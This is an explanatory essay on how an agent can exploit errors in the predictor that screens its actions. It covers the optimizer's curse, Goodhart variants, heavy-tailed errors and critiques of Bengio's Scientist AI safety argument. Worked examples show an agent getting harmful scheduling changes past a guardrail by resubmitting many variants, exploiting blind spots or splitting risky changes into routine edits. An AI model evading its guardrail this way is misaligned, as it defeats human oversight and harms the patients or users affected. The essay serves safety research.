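# How a capable agent can exploit the errors of the model that predicts its actions' consequences

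## An agent that proposes actions and a predictor that screens them

An AI agent is a system that pursues an objective by acting, for example by booking appointments, editing code, spending money or steering a vehicle. Several research groups propose to make such agents safer by putting a second model, the consequence predictor (or predictor), between the agent and the world. The predictor has no goals of its own. It estimates what a proposed action would lead to, and in particular its harm probability, which is the probability that the action, taken in the present situation, leads to an outcome that people have defined as harmful. A rule called the guardrail blocks any action whose estimated harm probability exceeds a threshold.

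This design is appealing because nobody has to understand or trust the agent if the predictor is good. But the agent chooses which actions the predictor judges, and an agent that searches through many possible actions tends to pick ones the predictor misjudges. This can happen even if the predictor is honest and nearly always right.

### One action, from proposal to execution

In a hypothetical case, a hospital asks an agent to shorten its waiting lists and lets it change the scheduling software. The managers define harm as a patient missing a treatment within ninety days because of the change, and set the threshold at 1%.

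1. The agent proposes a rule that deletes duplicate bookings, which would free several hundred slots a month.
2. The predictor takes the current state of the booking system and the proposed rule, and returns an estimated harm probability of 0.5%.
3. The guardrail compares 0.5% with 1%.
4. Since the estimate is below the threshold, the software installs the rule. Had the estimate been 2%, the guardrail would have refused, and the agent would have had to come back with another proposal or leave the decision to a manager.

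Now suppose that the cancer clinic enters a course of chemotherapy as several identical bookings a few days apart. The rule deletes all but the first, and the real harm probability is 40%. This is a miss, a harmful action that the predictor rates as safe enough to pass. If p is the real harm probability, q the estimate and t the threshold, a miss is an action with q ≤ t < p, and a false alarm is one with p ≤ t < q. For example, the guardrail might refuse a harmless rule that renames the clinic rooms because the predictor wrongly expects patients to go to the wrong door. False alarms make the agent less useful, while misses let through actions that can hurt people.

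Misses can cluster in one region of possible actions, called a blind spot. For example, if the predictor learned from records in which the cancer clinic rarely appears, it will probably misjudge many different changes that affect that clinic's bookings.

Abstention gives some protection, because the guardrail blocks any action for which the predictor gives no estimate. A predictor with no data on a newly installed pharmacy module, for example, should abstain on changes to that module. But abstention works only when the predictor can detect that its estimate would be unreliable. In the chemotherapy case it could not, and it returned an estimate of 0.5% that looked like any other.

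### What goes into the estimate

The predictor needs a world model to turn a proposed rule into a number. A world model is a description, usually learned from data, of how situations change in response to actions. The hospital's world model has to cover what staff and patients do after a booking disappears, as well as what happens in the database. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that without a world model one can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, and harm depends mostly on what the outputs cause.

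The agent's policy assigns an action to every situation. The predictor needs to assume something about this policy, because the effect of installing a rule now depends on what the agent does later.

The planning horizon is how far ahead the agent plans or the predictor looks, which here is ninety days. Its length matters because small errors add up. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, then a policy that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a thousand and ninety daily steps, this lower bound is about 91%.

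Finally, the posterior is the set of probabilities a reasoner gives to rival theories after taking the data into account. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, treat harm as a yes-or-no event whose probability depends on which theory of the world is true. Averaging over the posterior gives

P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory, data),

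where the sum runs over all the theories under consideration.

Suppose the hospital's predictor has two theories. In the first, duplicate bookings are clerical errors, and the rule has a 0.1% probability of harm. In the second, some duplicates are courses of treatment, and the probability is 40%. If the posterior probability of the clerical theory is 99%, the estimated risk is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.4, or about 0.5%, and the rule passes. At 95%, the estimate would be about 2.1%, and the guardrail would block the rule. The decision therefore depends on a few percentage points of belief in a theory for which the records held little evidence either way. The remedy in the 2024 paper is to bound the risk using cautious but plausible theories instead of the average.

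### Who proposes such guardrails

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has worked on several versions of this idea. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes one called Scientist AI. It has a world model that generates causal theories to explain the data, and an inference machine that answers questions using those theories, weighted by their posterior probability. As a guardrail, it collects the plausible readings of a safety instruction, estimates the probability that a proposed action violates at least one of them, and rejects the action if that probability is above a threshold. In the hospital example, it would have to account for whether "missing a treatment" includes one that the software moves by three weeks. It can also hand doubtful cases to humans. The design has it reject questions whose premise is nearly impossible, because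 a probability conditional on an impossible premise is undefined and a capable agent might find a loophole there.

The predictor's answers affect what happens in the world, so a predictor with preferences about the world could use its answers to pursue them. Even a goal that sounds harmless could cause trouble. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a system that maximises the long-term accuracy of its predictions, which it could do by making the world more predictable. They divide agency into three parts, and want to keep intelligence, reduce affordances (the available ways of acting on the world) and remove goal-directedness. Training therefore uses a fixed dataset with no feedback from the world. The model carries no memory from one query to the next, and every consistent query has exactly one correct probability, so the model has no freedom to choose an answer for its effects. They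 acknowledge that real training will only approximate this. Their short-term plan is more modest and adapts existing language models to the job.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a broader scheme, which they call "guaranteed safe AI". It requires a world model, a safety specification (a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable) and a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a formal proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. In the hospital, the managers' definition of harm serves as the specification, and the threshold check is a very weak verifier. The scheme requires more than the hospital has, including a world model that covers every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overstates rather than understates what could happen.

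An alternative to a fixed threshold on harm probability is to compare the predicted risk of releasing an output with the predicted risk of withholding it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule, and withholds the output if releasing it raises the log-odds of harm by at least a threshold α. If harm has a 1% chance when the output is withheld and a 2% chance when it is released, the difference in log-odds is about 0.7. The rule counts only the risk that releasing the output adds. It also assumes that doing nothing is the conservative choice, and the paper says that situations where abstaining is itself risky need a separate analysis.

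### A working system

Driving is one of those situations, because a guardrail that merely refuses to steer a car heading for an obstacle causes the crash. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a safety filter, a device from control theory. Its guardrail, ReGuard, pairs a monitor with a fallback policy. The monitor estimates how close the system would come to failure if it took the proposed action and the fallback policy then did its best to avoid failure. Closeness is measured by a vehicle's distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, or by the money left in a shopping agent's budget. When the monitor predicts failure, ReGuard replaces the agent's action with one from the fallback policy.

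ReGuard is a language model of about one billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning on simulated outcomes. When its fallback policy drove throughout, 77.3% of simulated trips reached the goal safely and 18.8% failed. For a version with direct access to the simulator's true state, 85.2% reached the goal safely and 13.2% failed. GPT-4o, prompted to do the same job without special training, failed on 68.2%. In the shopping test, ReGuard and GPT-4o each kept seven of eight starting carts within a $50 budget, but eight carts are too few to support a firm conclusion.

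ReGuard's advantage seems to come from looking ahead. Among the guardrails tested on three language-model agents of different sizes, it gave the highest rate of safe arrivals with all three. A monitor trained only to predict whether the next step would end in failure often detected danger too late for recovery.

In the driving results, ReGuard's miss rate matters more for what follows than the success rate. ReGuard correctly passed 99% of the actions after which its fallback policy could keep the vehicle safe, but it missed 44% of those after which the fallback policy could not. Pandya and colleagues attribute these misses to the monitor overestimating the fallback policy's ability to recover. Nobody had trained an agent to get past ReGuard, so the misses arose in ordinary driving. The method also needs a simulator with reliable outcome signals and a fixed definition of failure, both of which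 a driving game supplies but a hospital would struggle to provide.

### Lies, bad definitions and honest mistakes

A harmful action may get through this kind of guardrail because the predictor gave a deliberately false estimate. It might have had enough information to determine that the chemotherapy bookings were at risk, but returned 0.5% because it had come to favour some outcome. The non-agentic design is meant to prevent this, and the safety argument in the 2026 paper is about this danger.

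Alternatively, the definition of harm may have been wrong. Suppose the new rule never makes a patient miss a treatment but delays hundreds of them by a month. The predictor may correctly predict every delay and still give a low probability of harm, because the managers' definition left delays out. Dalrymple and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A stand-in for harm that works in normal conditions can stop matching real harm when an agent optimises against it. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of definition to the designers, and remark in their 2026 paper that a definition that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

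The remaining possibility is that the predictor was honest and the definition was sound, but the estimate was wrong. "Honest" in the 2026 paper means calibrated and non-strategic, and an honest predictor can still be wrong because it had too little data, a bad prior or too little computation. The paper's safety argument does not cover harms from honest, uncoordinated mistakes. Such mistakes are still to be expected. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that many machine-learning methods tend to be "confidently incorrect in novel situations", and that using powerful AI systems is likely to create novel situations.

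If the agent proposed actions at random, an honest predictor's rare mistakes would stay rare among the actions it judged. But the hospital's agent may draft a thousand rules and submit the one that frees the most slots. The rule that deletes chemotherapy bookings frees many slots because the bookings it deletes are real. The agent can choose an action that the predictor misjudges without knowing about the error or intending any harm. This effect is closely related to what decision theorists call the optimizer's curse. Neither a more honest predictor nor a better definition of harm would remove the effect.

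To keep an agent from getting around its guardrail, Bengio and colleagues require the guardrail to be at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards. That is a demanding condition if agents keep improving, and it means giving up on screening a powerful agent with a simpler model that people understand better. ReGuard did help agents larger than itself, but the task was narrow and the agents were not looking for its errors. Researchers still need to find out whether a predictor can stay reliable when the agent has more knowledge, computation or attempts than it does and, if so, how large a margin of caution or how many predictors with different errors this would take.

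## How choosing among many actions selects the predictor's mistakes

Suppose the hospital's agent drafts a thousand scheduling rules and submits the one with the best prediction. A rule is more likely to come top if the predictor has erred in its favour, so the prediction for the submitted rule will be too favourable on average, even if the predictor's errors average out to zero over the thousand rules. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) proves that this happens in any decision of this kind.

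### The optimizer's curse

Their setting has N options with true values μ₁, …, μ_N. An option's true value is what an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power would find. A real analysis produces estimates V₁, …, V_N, which are unbiased, meaning each is right on average whatever the true values are. The decision-maker takes the option with the highest estimate.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the chosen option disappoints on average. Let c be the chosen option and b the option that is truly best. Then

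V_c − μ_c ≥ V_c − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b.

The first inequality holds because no true value is higher than μ_b, and the second because no estimate is higher than V_c. The right-hand side averages zero because the estimate for b is unbiased. So the chosen option's estimate minus its true value averages at least zero, and more than zero if the noise ever lifts another option's estimate above b's. The proof requires no assumption about the shape of the error distribution.

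The size of the effect is easiest to calculate when all the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed (they follow a bell curve). If Φ(x) is the probability that one error, measured in standard deviations, is below x, then the probability that all N errors are below x is Φ(x)^N. The average of the largest error is therefore

κ_N = ∫ x · N · Φ(x)^(N−1) · φ(x) dx,

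where φ is the density of the bell curve. This integral has no simple closed form, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares several good approximations. It also gives the upper bound √(2 ln N), which is too high for small N but shows how slowly the error grows.

Suppose every rule the hospital's agent drafts would actually cause five missed treatments a year, and the predictor's estimates have a standard deviation of one. The agent submits the rule with the fewest predicted missed treatments.

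| Rules drafted | Average error of the best-looking rule (standard deviations) | Its predicted missed treatments a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 0.1 |

The rules are equally bad and the predictor equally accurate in every row. The rows differ only in search pressure, which is how strongly the executed action has been selected. Here, that is the number of drafts. With a million drafts, a rule that causes five missed treatments looks almost harmless.

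The curse is worst when the options are equally good, because even perfect estimates could not distinguish them. It weakens as their true values move apart. For three options, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations if the true values are equal and 0.54 if they lie one standard deviation apart. The original paper gave 0.22 for the second case, which greatly overstated how quickly the curse weakens. Smith and Winkler published a correction in 2007 after a reader found an error in their simulation.

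Selection amplifies errors specific to one option, so errors that all the options share also do less damage. If the predictor overestimates how many patients the hospital treats, it misjudges every rule in the same direction, and the agent gains nothing from the error by picking one rule over another.

Selection also favours the options with the noisiest estimates. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with boxes of gold coins. One box is estimated to hold 50 coins, give or take about one. Nine others each hold 45, but their estimates can be off by up to 19. In the commenter's random draw, one of the nine had an estimate of 60, so choosing the highest estimate meant taking a box with fewer coins. Similarly, an agent that ranks actions by their predicted consequences will tend to choose those the predictor knows least about.

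A threshold can select for the predictor's mistakes even when there is only one candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers language-model systems that adopt a change to themselves if it tests well. Suppose a change makes the system worse by an amount e, and the test has normal noise with standard deviation e. The test's error averages zero over all trials, but it averages about 1.53e in the roughly 16% of trials where the measured effect is positive and the system adopts the change. Similarly, a guardrail passes harmful actions only when the predictor has underestimated their harm.

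### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence. The decision-maker states a prior (the probabilities given to the possible true values before seeing any estimates), describes how noisy the estimates are, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate a revised value for each option. If everything is normal, the revision moves each estimate towards the prior average:

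revised value = prior average + h² × (estimate − prior average),

where h² is the fraction of the variation in the estimates that comes from real differences between the options. With h² at one half, an estimate four points above average becomes two points above. In the hospital table h² is zero, since the rules do not differ at all, and the revision would return every rule's prediction to five missed treatments.

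If all the estimates are equally noisy and share a prior, the revision doesn't change which option ranks first. It still matters for a guardrail, because a guardrail compares the estimate with a fixed threshold. A rule that looked safe at 1.8 missed treatments may be far over the limit once its predicted harm is revised towards the average.

On average, the chosen action no longer turns out worse than its revised value, provided that the prior and the description of the noise are right. Ben-Haim objects that it is unclear where the prior and the noise description would come from. A consequence predictor would need a sound prior for kinds of action nobody has tried. The remedy also assumes that whoever chooses the action relies on the estimates alone, but an agent may well know something the predictor does not.

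### A guardrail that errs once in a million times

The agent will more often rank actions by its own payoff, such as the number of appointment slots freed, than by the predictor's estimates. The predictor then determines only whether an action is allowed. This different kind of selection can cause frequent harm even when the predictor very rarely misses a harmful action.

Suppose that 1% of the agent's proposals are harmful. The predictor passes 95% of the harmless ones and 1 in 10,000 of the harmful ones. For a randomly chosen proposal,

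P(harmful and passes) = 0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000001,

P(harmless and passes) = 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405.

Dividing the first number by the sum of the two gives the probability that a randomly chosen passing action is harmful, which is about one in a million. The guardrail would therefore look excellent to anyone who tested it on random proposals.

Now suppose that the agent drafts a million proposals and ranks them by payoff, and that the hospital's software executes the highest-ranked one that passes. Suppose also that every harmful proposal pays more than every harmless one. The executed action is then harmful whenever at least one harmful proposal gets past the predictor, and the probability of that is

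1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%.

The predictor is as accurate as before. On average, it blocks all but about one of the roughly 10,000 harmful proposals. But if one gets through, it ranks first among the passing proposals, so the software executes it.

The probability of harm would be 0.1% with a thousand proposals, about 9.5% with 100,000, and more than 99.99% with ten million. If the predictor missed a tenth as often, the probability with a million proposals would fall from 63% to 9.5%, but the agent could cancel this improvement by drafting ten times as many proposals.

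For this to happen, the agent only has to sort the possible actions by payoff and take the first one that passes, which requires no deception.

### What the 63% depends on

The risk grows with the number of proposals mainly because we assumed that harmful proposals bring the agent more reward. If reward were unrelated to harm, the top-ranked passing action would be no more likely to be harmful than a random passing action, and the risk would stay at about one in a million however many proposals the agent drafted. An agent whose reward is unrelated to harm therefore selects for misses far less than one that gains from harmful actions. If harmful actions brought less reward than harmless ones, drafting more proposals would reduce the risk.

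In an intermediate case, payoffs follow bell curves of equal width, and the average payoff is one standard deviation higher for harmful proposals than for harmless ones. With a million proposals, the executed action is then harmful about once in 11,000 times. That is about eighty times the rate for random passing actions, but far below 63%. An advantage of two standard deviations raises the risk to about 0.3%, and three raises it to about 3.5%.

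The size of the advantage depends on the task. It seems likely to be positive in many tasks, because precautions use resources that an agent could put toward its objective. For example, cancelling real treatments frees more slots than removing clerical duplicates.

The calculation also assumes that misses are independent, which is false if the predictor has blind spots. Suppose the 10,000 harmful proposals belong to a hundred families of a hundred similar rules, and the predictor either passes or blocks each family as a whole. The average miss rate is still 1 in 10,000, but there are only a hundred separate chances of a miss, so the probability of harm falls to about 1%. Clustered misses therefore make harm less likely in a single decision than independent misses do.

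A predictor's blind spot persists, so an agent that has found one family of harmful rules that passes can use it again. An agent that learns from past approvals may also draft more of its proposals in the blind spot. If the predictor misses one in ten harmful actions there, seven such proposals give a better than even chance that at least one gets through. The million proposals in the original calculation represent an undirected search, and a directed search could need far fewer.

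Finally, the agent has to be able to submit proposals in order of preference until one passes. If it could submit only its first choice, that proposal would almost certainly be harmful, but the guardrail would block it 9,999 times out of 10,000. This is one reason to limit the number of candidates an agent may try.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law applies to the predictor's estimates as well as to the definition of harm. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the term for any case in which optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and describes four variants, which often occur together. For a guardrail, the goal is that actions are safe, and the proxy is the predictor's estimate that they are.

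Regressional Goodhart is the optimizer's curse. The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. A predictor trained on only a few dozen bookings from each clinic will underestimate the risk for some clinics by chance, and the rules that look safest will tend to involve those clinics. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which discusses the same four variants, calls it the easiest to beat because Bayes' rule can correct for it. Both are right, because the correction improves the estimate of the chosen action's safety but does not remove the noise.

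In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Suppose the predictor learned from records in which clinics overbooked by at most 10%, and in that range each extra percentage point caused slightly more missed treatments. The agent then proposes to overbook by 60%. The true relationship may be a curve whose bend was too slight to notice in the records. Or the hospital may start sending patients elsewhere once its waiting rooms are full, so the relationship changes above some level of overbooking. Manheim and Garrabrant call the first case model insufficiency and the second a change in regime. Ordinary proposals are safe from both, but strong optimisation leads the agent away from them. Planners that search inside a learned world model fail in a similar way, which researchers call model exploitation.

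Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a correlation as if it were a cause. Patients who confirm their appointments rarely miss them, because most of them already intend to come. A predictor may learn this correlation without learning the reason for it. If the agent proposes a rule that marks every booking as confirmed, the predictor will predict fewer missed appointments, even though the patients have not changed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. If longer answers tend to be better because they contain more information, a reward model (a model trained to score answers as people would) may learn to reward length. Selecting for its score then produces longer answers that are no better.

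Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own goals that responds to the proxy. For instance, an agent that understands the guardrail might split a risky change into ten routine-looking edits, each of which passes. Manheim and Garrabrant also show how an agent can benefit from the guardrail's selection. Let the guardrail's score be M = G + X, where G is real safety and X is an error that averages zero. The agent ranks its options by its own goal multiplied by X. Across all options, this ranking doesn't help the agent, because the positive and negative values of X cancel out. But the guardrail keeps only options with high scores, and X tends to be positive among those, so the agent's ranking of the remaining options favours its own goal.

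Developers can produce the adversarial variant by accident. If they penalize the agent during training for every proposal the guardrail refuses, they reward it for getting approval, whether by proposing safer actions or by finding ones the predictor misjudges. Manheim and Garrabrant call such incentive failures cobra effects, after the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

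Only the adversarial variant involves an agent that responds to the guardrail. The 2022 paper on reward models says this variant was not expected in its experiments, because the models were not capable enough to follow adversarial strategies. It cautions against extrapolating its results to models that are capable enough.

### Why the tails of the errors matter

Because of the optimizer's curse, the option with the highest predicted value tends to be worse than predicted. Searching can still be worthwhile, because that option may be much better than an average one. Whether more search improves the real outcome depends largely on how often the predictor makes very large errors.

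Let M = G + X again, where M is now the predicted value of an action, G its true value and X the error. Suppose first that G and X are independent and both follow a standard bell curve. If the agent chooses the action with the highest predicted value, then on average half of that value is real and half is error. The chosen action's true value averages about 1.1 with ten actions to choose from, 2.3 with a thousand and 3.4 with a million. Choosing among more actions therefore increases the average error, but it also improves the average outcome.

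Now suppose that very large errors are more common, and that the error X exceeds x with probability 1/x² for any x above 1. Among a million actions, the largest error will be around 1,000, while the highest true value will be only about 5. The action with the best prediction ranks first because of its error, and its true value is close to the average. For example, a predictor may usually be off by a few slots, but occasionally treat minutes as hours and overestimate by thousands. The agent would then choose rules for which the predictor made this mistake.

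Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results. They study the average true value of actions that score above a cut-off, as the cut-off rises without limit. Both results assume that the error is independent of the true value. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of large errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If the error's tail is slightly heavier than this definition requires, and sufficiently heavier than the true value's tail, the average true value approaches what it would be with no selection. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential curve, the average true value rises without limit, as long as the true value itself has no upper limit.

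An action's score is the sum of its true value and the predictor's error. With light tails, a very high score most likely comes from the true value and the error both being fairly high. With heavy-tailed errors, it most likely comes from an enormous error alone.

Keeping the agent's behaviour close to that of a trusted baseline does not necessarily help. Kwa and colleagues study a common way to do this, a penalty on Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. When errors are heavy-tailed, an agent can raise its average score without limit by very rarely choosing extremely overrated actions. Its behaviour hardly differs from the baseline by this measure, and its actions may be no better than the baseline's.

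A harm probability lies between 0 and 1, so its error cannot have a heavy tail. The results about heavy tails matter for predictions of quantities, such as the number of slots freed or patients harmed. Capping such predictions prevents the catastrophic case but can discard important information. Kwa and colleagues describe a stock-trading agent that would have no reason to care about huge losses if its rewards were capped.

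El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the correlation between score and true value among the top-scoring options. In weak Goodhart this correlation falls to zero, which makes further selection useless, while in strong Goodhart it becomes negative, which makes further selection harmful. They find that strong Goodhart can occur if the errors follow a power law (a heavy tail like the 1/x² above) and have a heavier tail than the true value.

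They also estimate how selective one can safely be. If the overall correlation between score and true value is ρ, then with heavy-tailed errors, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, that means keeping at least the top 14%. With normal errors, the limit they estimate for the same correlation is roughly one option in 50 billion. A predictor's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how selective one can safely be, unless one also knows the shape of its errors.

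The results so far mostly assume that the errors are independent of the true values. There is good reason to doubt this for a consequence predictor, because it will probably make its worst mistakes on unusual actions, which may also be the most dangerous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance for every true value, but has its heaviest tail where the true value is worst. As selection gets stronger, the expected true value falls without limit.

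Light tails do not solve the problem if the predictor's errors depend on the true value. In an example by Kwa and colleagues, the true value follows a standard bell curve. The predictor makes no errors when the true value is below −1 or above 1, and makes unbiased, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of two in between. A very high score then nearly always belongs to a mediocre action with a large positive error, because excellent actions are much rarer. Kwa and colleagues state that the average true value goes to 0 as selection gets stronger. It actually goes to 1, since selection still favours the upper end of the middle range. Their conclusion still holds, because even unlimited search cannot raise the average above 1.

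Later work has extended these results. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) removes the independence assumption from the theory. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) ranks the known cases as benign, weak, strong and catastrophic. In the benign case, the true value has the heavier tail and optimisation stays useful.

Limited evidence about the tails of real models' errors comes from reward models, not consequence predictors. Kwa and colleagues had the reward model Starling 7B-alpha score 16,000 texts written by a language model, and the scores followed a bell curve fairly closely. Its scores for 30,000 random strings could have fitted either a light or a heavy tail. An automated search for highly rated strings found no extreme scores, but it covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible strings. These tests measured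 scores rather than errors, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

If the errors were light-tailed and independent of the true value, more optimisation should have kept improving the true outcome, but the 2022 experiments on reward models found that heavy optimisation eventually made answers worse. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the true value, because the features that earn an answer an undeservedly high score also tend to make it worse. They leave open the possibility that stronger searches would find heavy tails. If a consequence predictor's errors are similar, its developers would need to know both how heavy the tails are and whether the actions it overrates most are the harmful ones before concluding that it can withstand a search.

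## Why an honest predictor can still be exploited

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues argue that training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that underestimates harm to serve a hidden goal. Their argument concerns errors that arise within the predictor. But an honest predictor still makes scattered mistakes, and an agent that searches for actions whose harm the predictor underestimates can produce the same series of errors that a scheming predictor would have had to plan.

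### The argument for a safe predictor

The designers first choose a harmful event, H. A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a set limit, A_safe, compared with a system that withholds every answer. A_safe covers the whole deployment, but the guardrail checks each output separately against its threshold α.

The argument covers only harms that a single wrong prediction is unlikely to cause. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, where H is severe harm to many initially healthy users. To cause H, the chatbot would probably have to influence users gradually, say through 100 critical replies to each of 100 users. The predictor would then have to underestimate the harm of all 10,000 replies.

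Bengio and colleagues claim that predictors with such a pattern of errors are rare, even among well-trained ones. They sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss, which measures how far a predictor's answers are from the posterior, the ideal answer given the data. Predictors in the same band are about equally wrong overall, but their errors can fall in many different places, and very few are wrong on exactly the replies that matter. As an illustration, if 1% of the predictors in a band misjudged any given reply, independently of the other replies, the fraction that misjudged all 10,000 replies would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^-20,000. The theorem does not assume independence.

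An appendix gives a geometric reason for the rarity. It represents a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with roughly one direction for every possible question. If the arrow points in a random direction, the fraction of its squared length in the harmful directions equals, on average, the fraction of directions that are harmful. With 10,000 directions, of which 100 are harmful, that average is 1%, and the probability of reaching 10% is below 10^-313 by the paper's formula. The estimate can fail if the loss barely penalises errors in the harmful directions, because a predictor could then make large errors there and still have a low loss.

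The argument also holds only if training does not select for dangerous predictors. The dataset is fixed for this reason, which rules out reinforcement learning on real outcomes. The developers also must not choose among saved versions of the predictor by their accuracy after deployment. Without feedback from real outcomes, training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident, for example if they had unusual gradients that the training algorithm responds to.

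### The bound and its two factors

These premises lead to the paper's main theorem, which holds at every step of training:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any loss band before training, when the predictor's parameters are still random. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the fraction within a band. If R_shell were one in a trillion and C_bad were a thousand, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

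The proof is short. After training, the dangerous fraction in each band is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all the bands is also at most C_bad × R_shell. It is harder to show that the two factors are small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly in practice. They propose that red teams search narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors. Such a search could refute the claim that R_shell is small by finding many of them, but it could not prove the claim.

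Another necessary assumption is that a guardrail using the ideal posterior would keep the whole deployment within A_safe. Checking each output separately does not guarantee this, because many individually acceptable outputs could add up to a harmful result. One suggested remedy is to divide a total risk budget among the outputs.

### What the argument leaves out

Bengio and colleagues exclude honest and uncoordinated mistakes, adversarial queries, deliberate misuse, and the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. They treat the posterior as the standard of truth, so their theorem does not show whether the data contain enough information to recognise a hazard.

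These exclusions cover much of what a guardrail has to deal with. LawZero (2026), the nonprofit where Bengio leads the research, listed honest mistakes and larger agentic systems among them when it announced the paper. In the same announcement, its senior director of research and development, Iulian Serban, called the predictor "the ideal solution for monitoring and guard-railing frontier AI systems". Honest mistakes already matter in practice, since *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that giving world-model predictions more influence over an agent did not steadily make it safer.

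*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that a neutral predictor can keep an untrusted system in check, much as a limited but trustworthy verifier checks the claims of a powerful prover in a proof system. But in a sound proof system, the verifier rarely accepts a false claim whatever the prover tries. Being right about nearly all ordinary proposals does not give a predictor the same protection against proposals chosen because they are likely to pass.

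### Coordinated errors and selected errors

Suppose the hospital's agent could greatly shorten the waiting lists by taking patients off long-term follow-up at twenty clinics. Each clinic needs a separate software change, every change is harmful, and the predictor misses 1 in 10,000 harmful changes at random. If the agent submits one version of each change, the probability that all twenty pass is 0.0001^20, or 10^-80.

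But the agent can try different versions of a change, for example with different timing or a different order of removing patients, and move on to the next clinic as soon as one passes.

| Versions the agent can try for each change | Probability that it gets all twenty changes through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-80 |
| 1,000 | 4 × 10^-21 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 30,000 | 36% |
| 100,000 | more than 99.9% |

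The agent needs about 10,000 attempts per clinic on average, or 200,000 in total, because it keeps each success while it works on the next change. If it had to submit all twenty changes as one package that passed only when the predictor misjudged every part, it would need around 10^80 packages.

The predictor's errors are random and unrelated to one another, but they are safe only if nothing selects among them. The agent combines the errors that serve its plan and discards the versions of an action that are refused.

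In the chatbot example, 10^-20,000 is the probability that a randomly drawn predictor misjudges all 10,000 fixed replies. In deployment, however, the predictor is fixed and the chatbot chooses the replies. If the predictor misses a random 1% of the harmful replies available at each turn, a chatbot that can try 1,500 versions per turn has about a 99.7% chance of getting a harmful reply accepted on all 10,000 turns.

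This undermines the premise that R_shell is small, but it does not contradict the theorem. Whether a predictor is dangerous depends on which system sends it proposals after deployment. If that system searches hard enough, and the posterior accounts for this, then nearly every predictor with random misses at these rates would count as dangerous, and dangerous predictors would be common in their loss band. The danger would be hard to detect from a low training loss, because even a good predictor normally has a few scattered misses.

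This conclusion is an inference from the paper's definitions. Bengio and colleagues neither state nor deny it, since they leave agents built on the predictor out of scope. But Bengio described the underlying problem before the paper came out, in an interview that Rob Wiblin recorded for 80,000 Hours in April 2026. He said that a separately trained agent much smarter than the guardrail could find proposals that the guardrail misjudges, and might learn to do so from records of what the guardrail had rejected. He called the completely adversarial case "hopeless" because no guardrail will ever be perfect.

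The calculation assumes that the misses are random and that refusals have no consequences for the agent. If the 100,000 versions of each change fell into 1,000 groups, and all the versions in a group passed or failed together, the probability of getting all twenty changes through would drop to about 4 × 10^-21. But if one blind spot covered all twenty clinics, the agent would have to find it only once.

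Some published criticism of Scientist AI concerns other weaknesses. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, which discusses the 2024 and 2025 papers, argues that the case for a predictor without goals stops applying once someone adds scaffolding, the software that turns its answers into actions. No theorem about training can prevent people from adding it. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that the predictor might recommend building an agent, and that understanding the world may be impossible without acting in it. Even if none of these objections applied, the predictor would still make mistakes that an agent could exploit.

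### Possible replies

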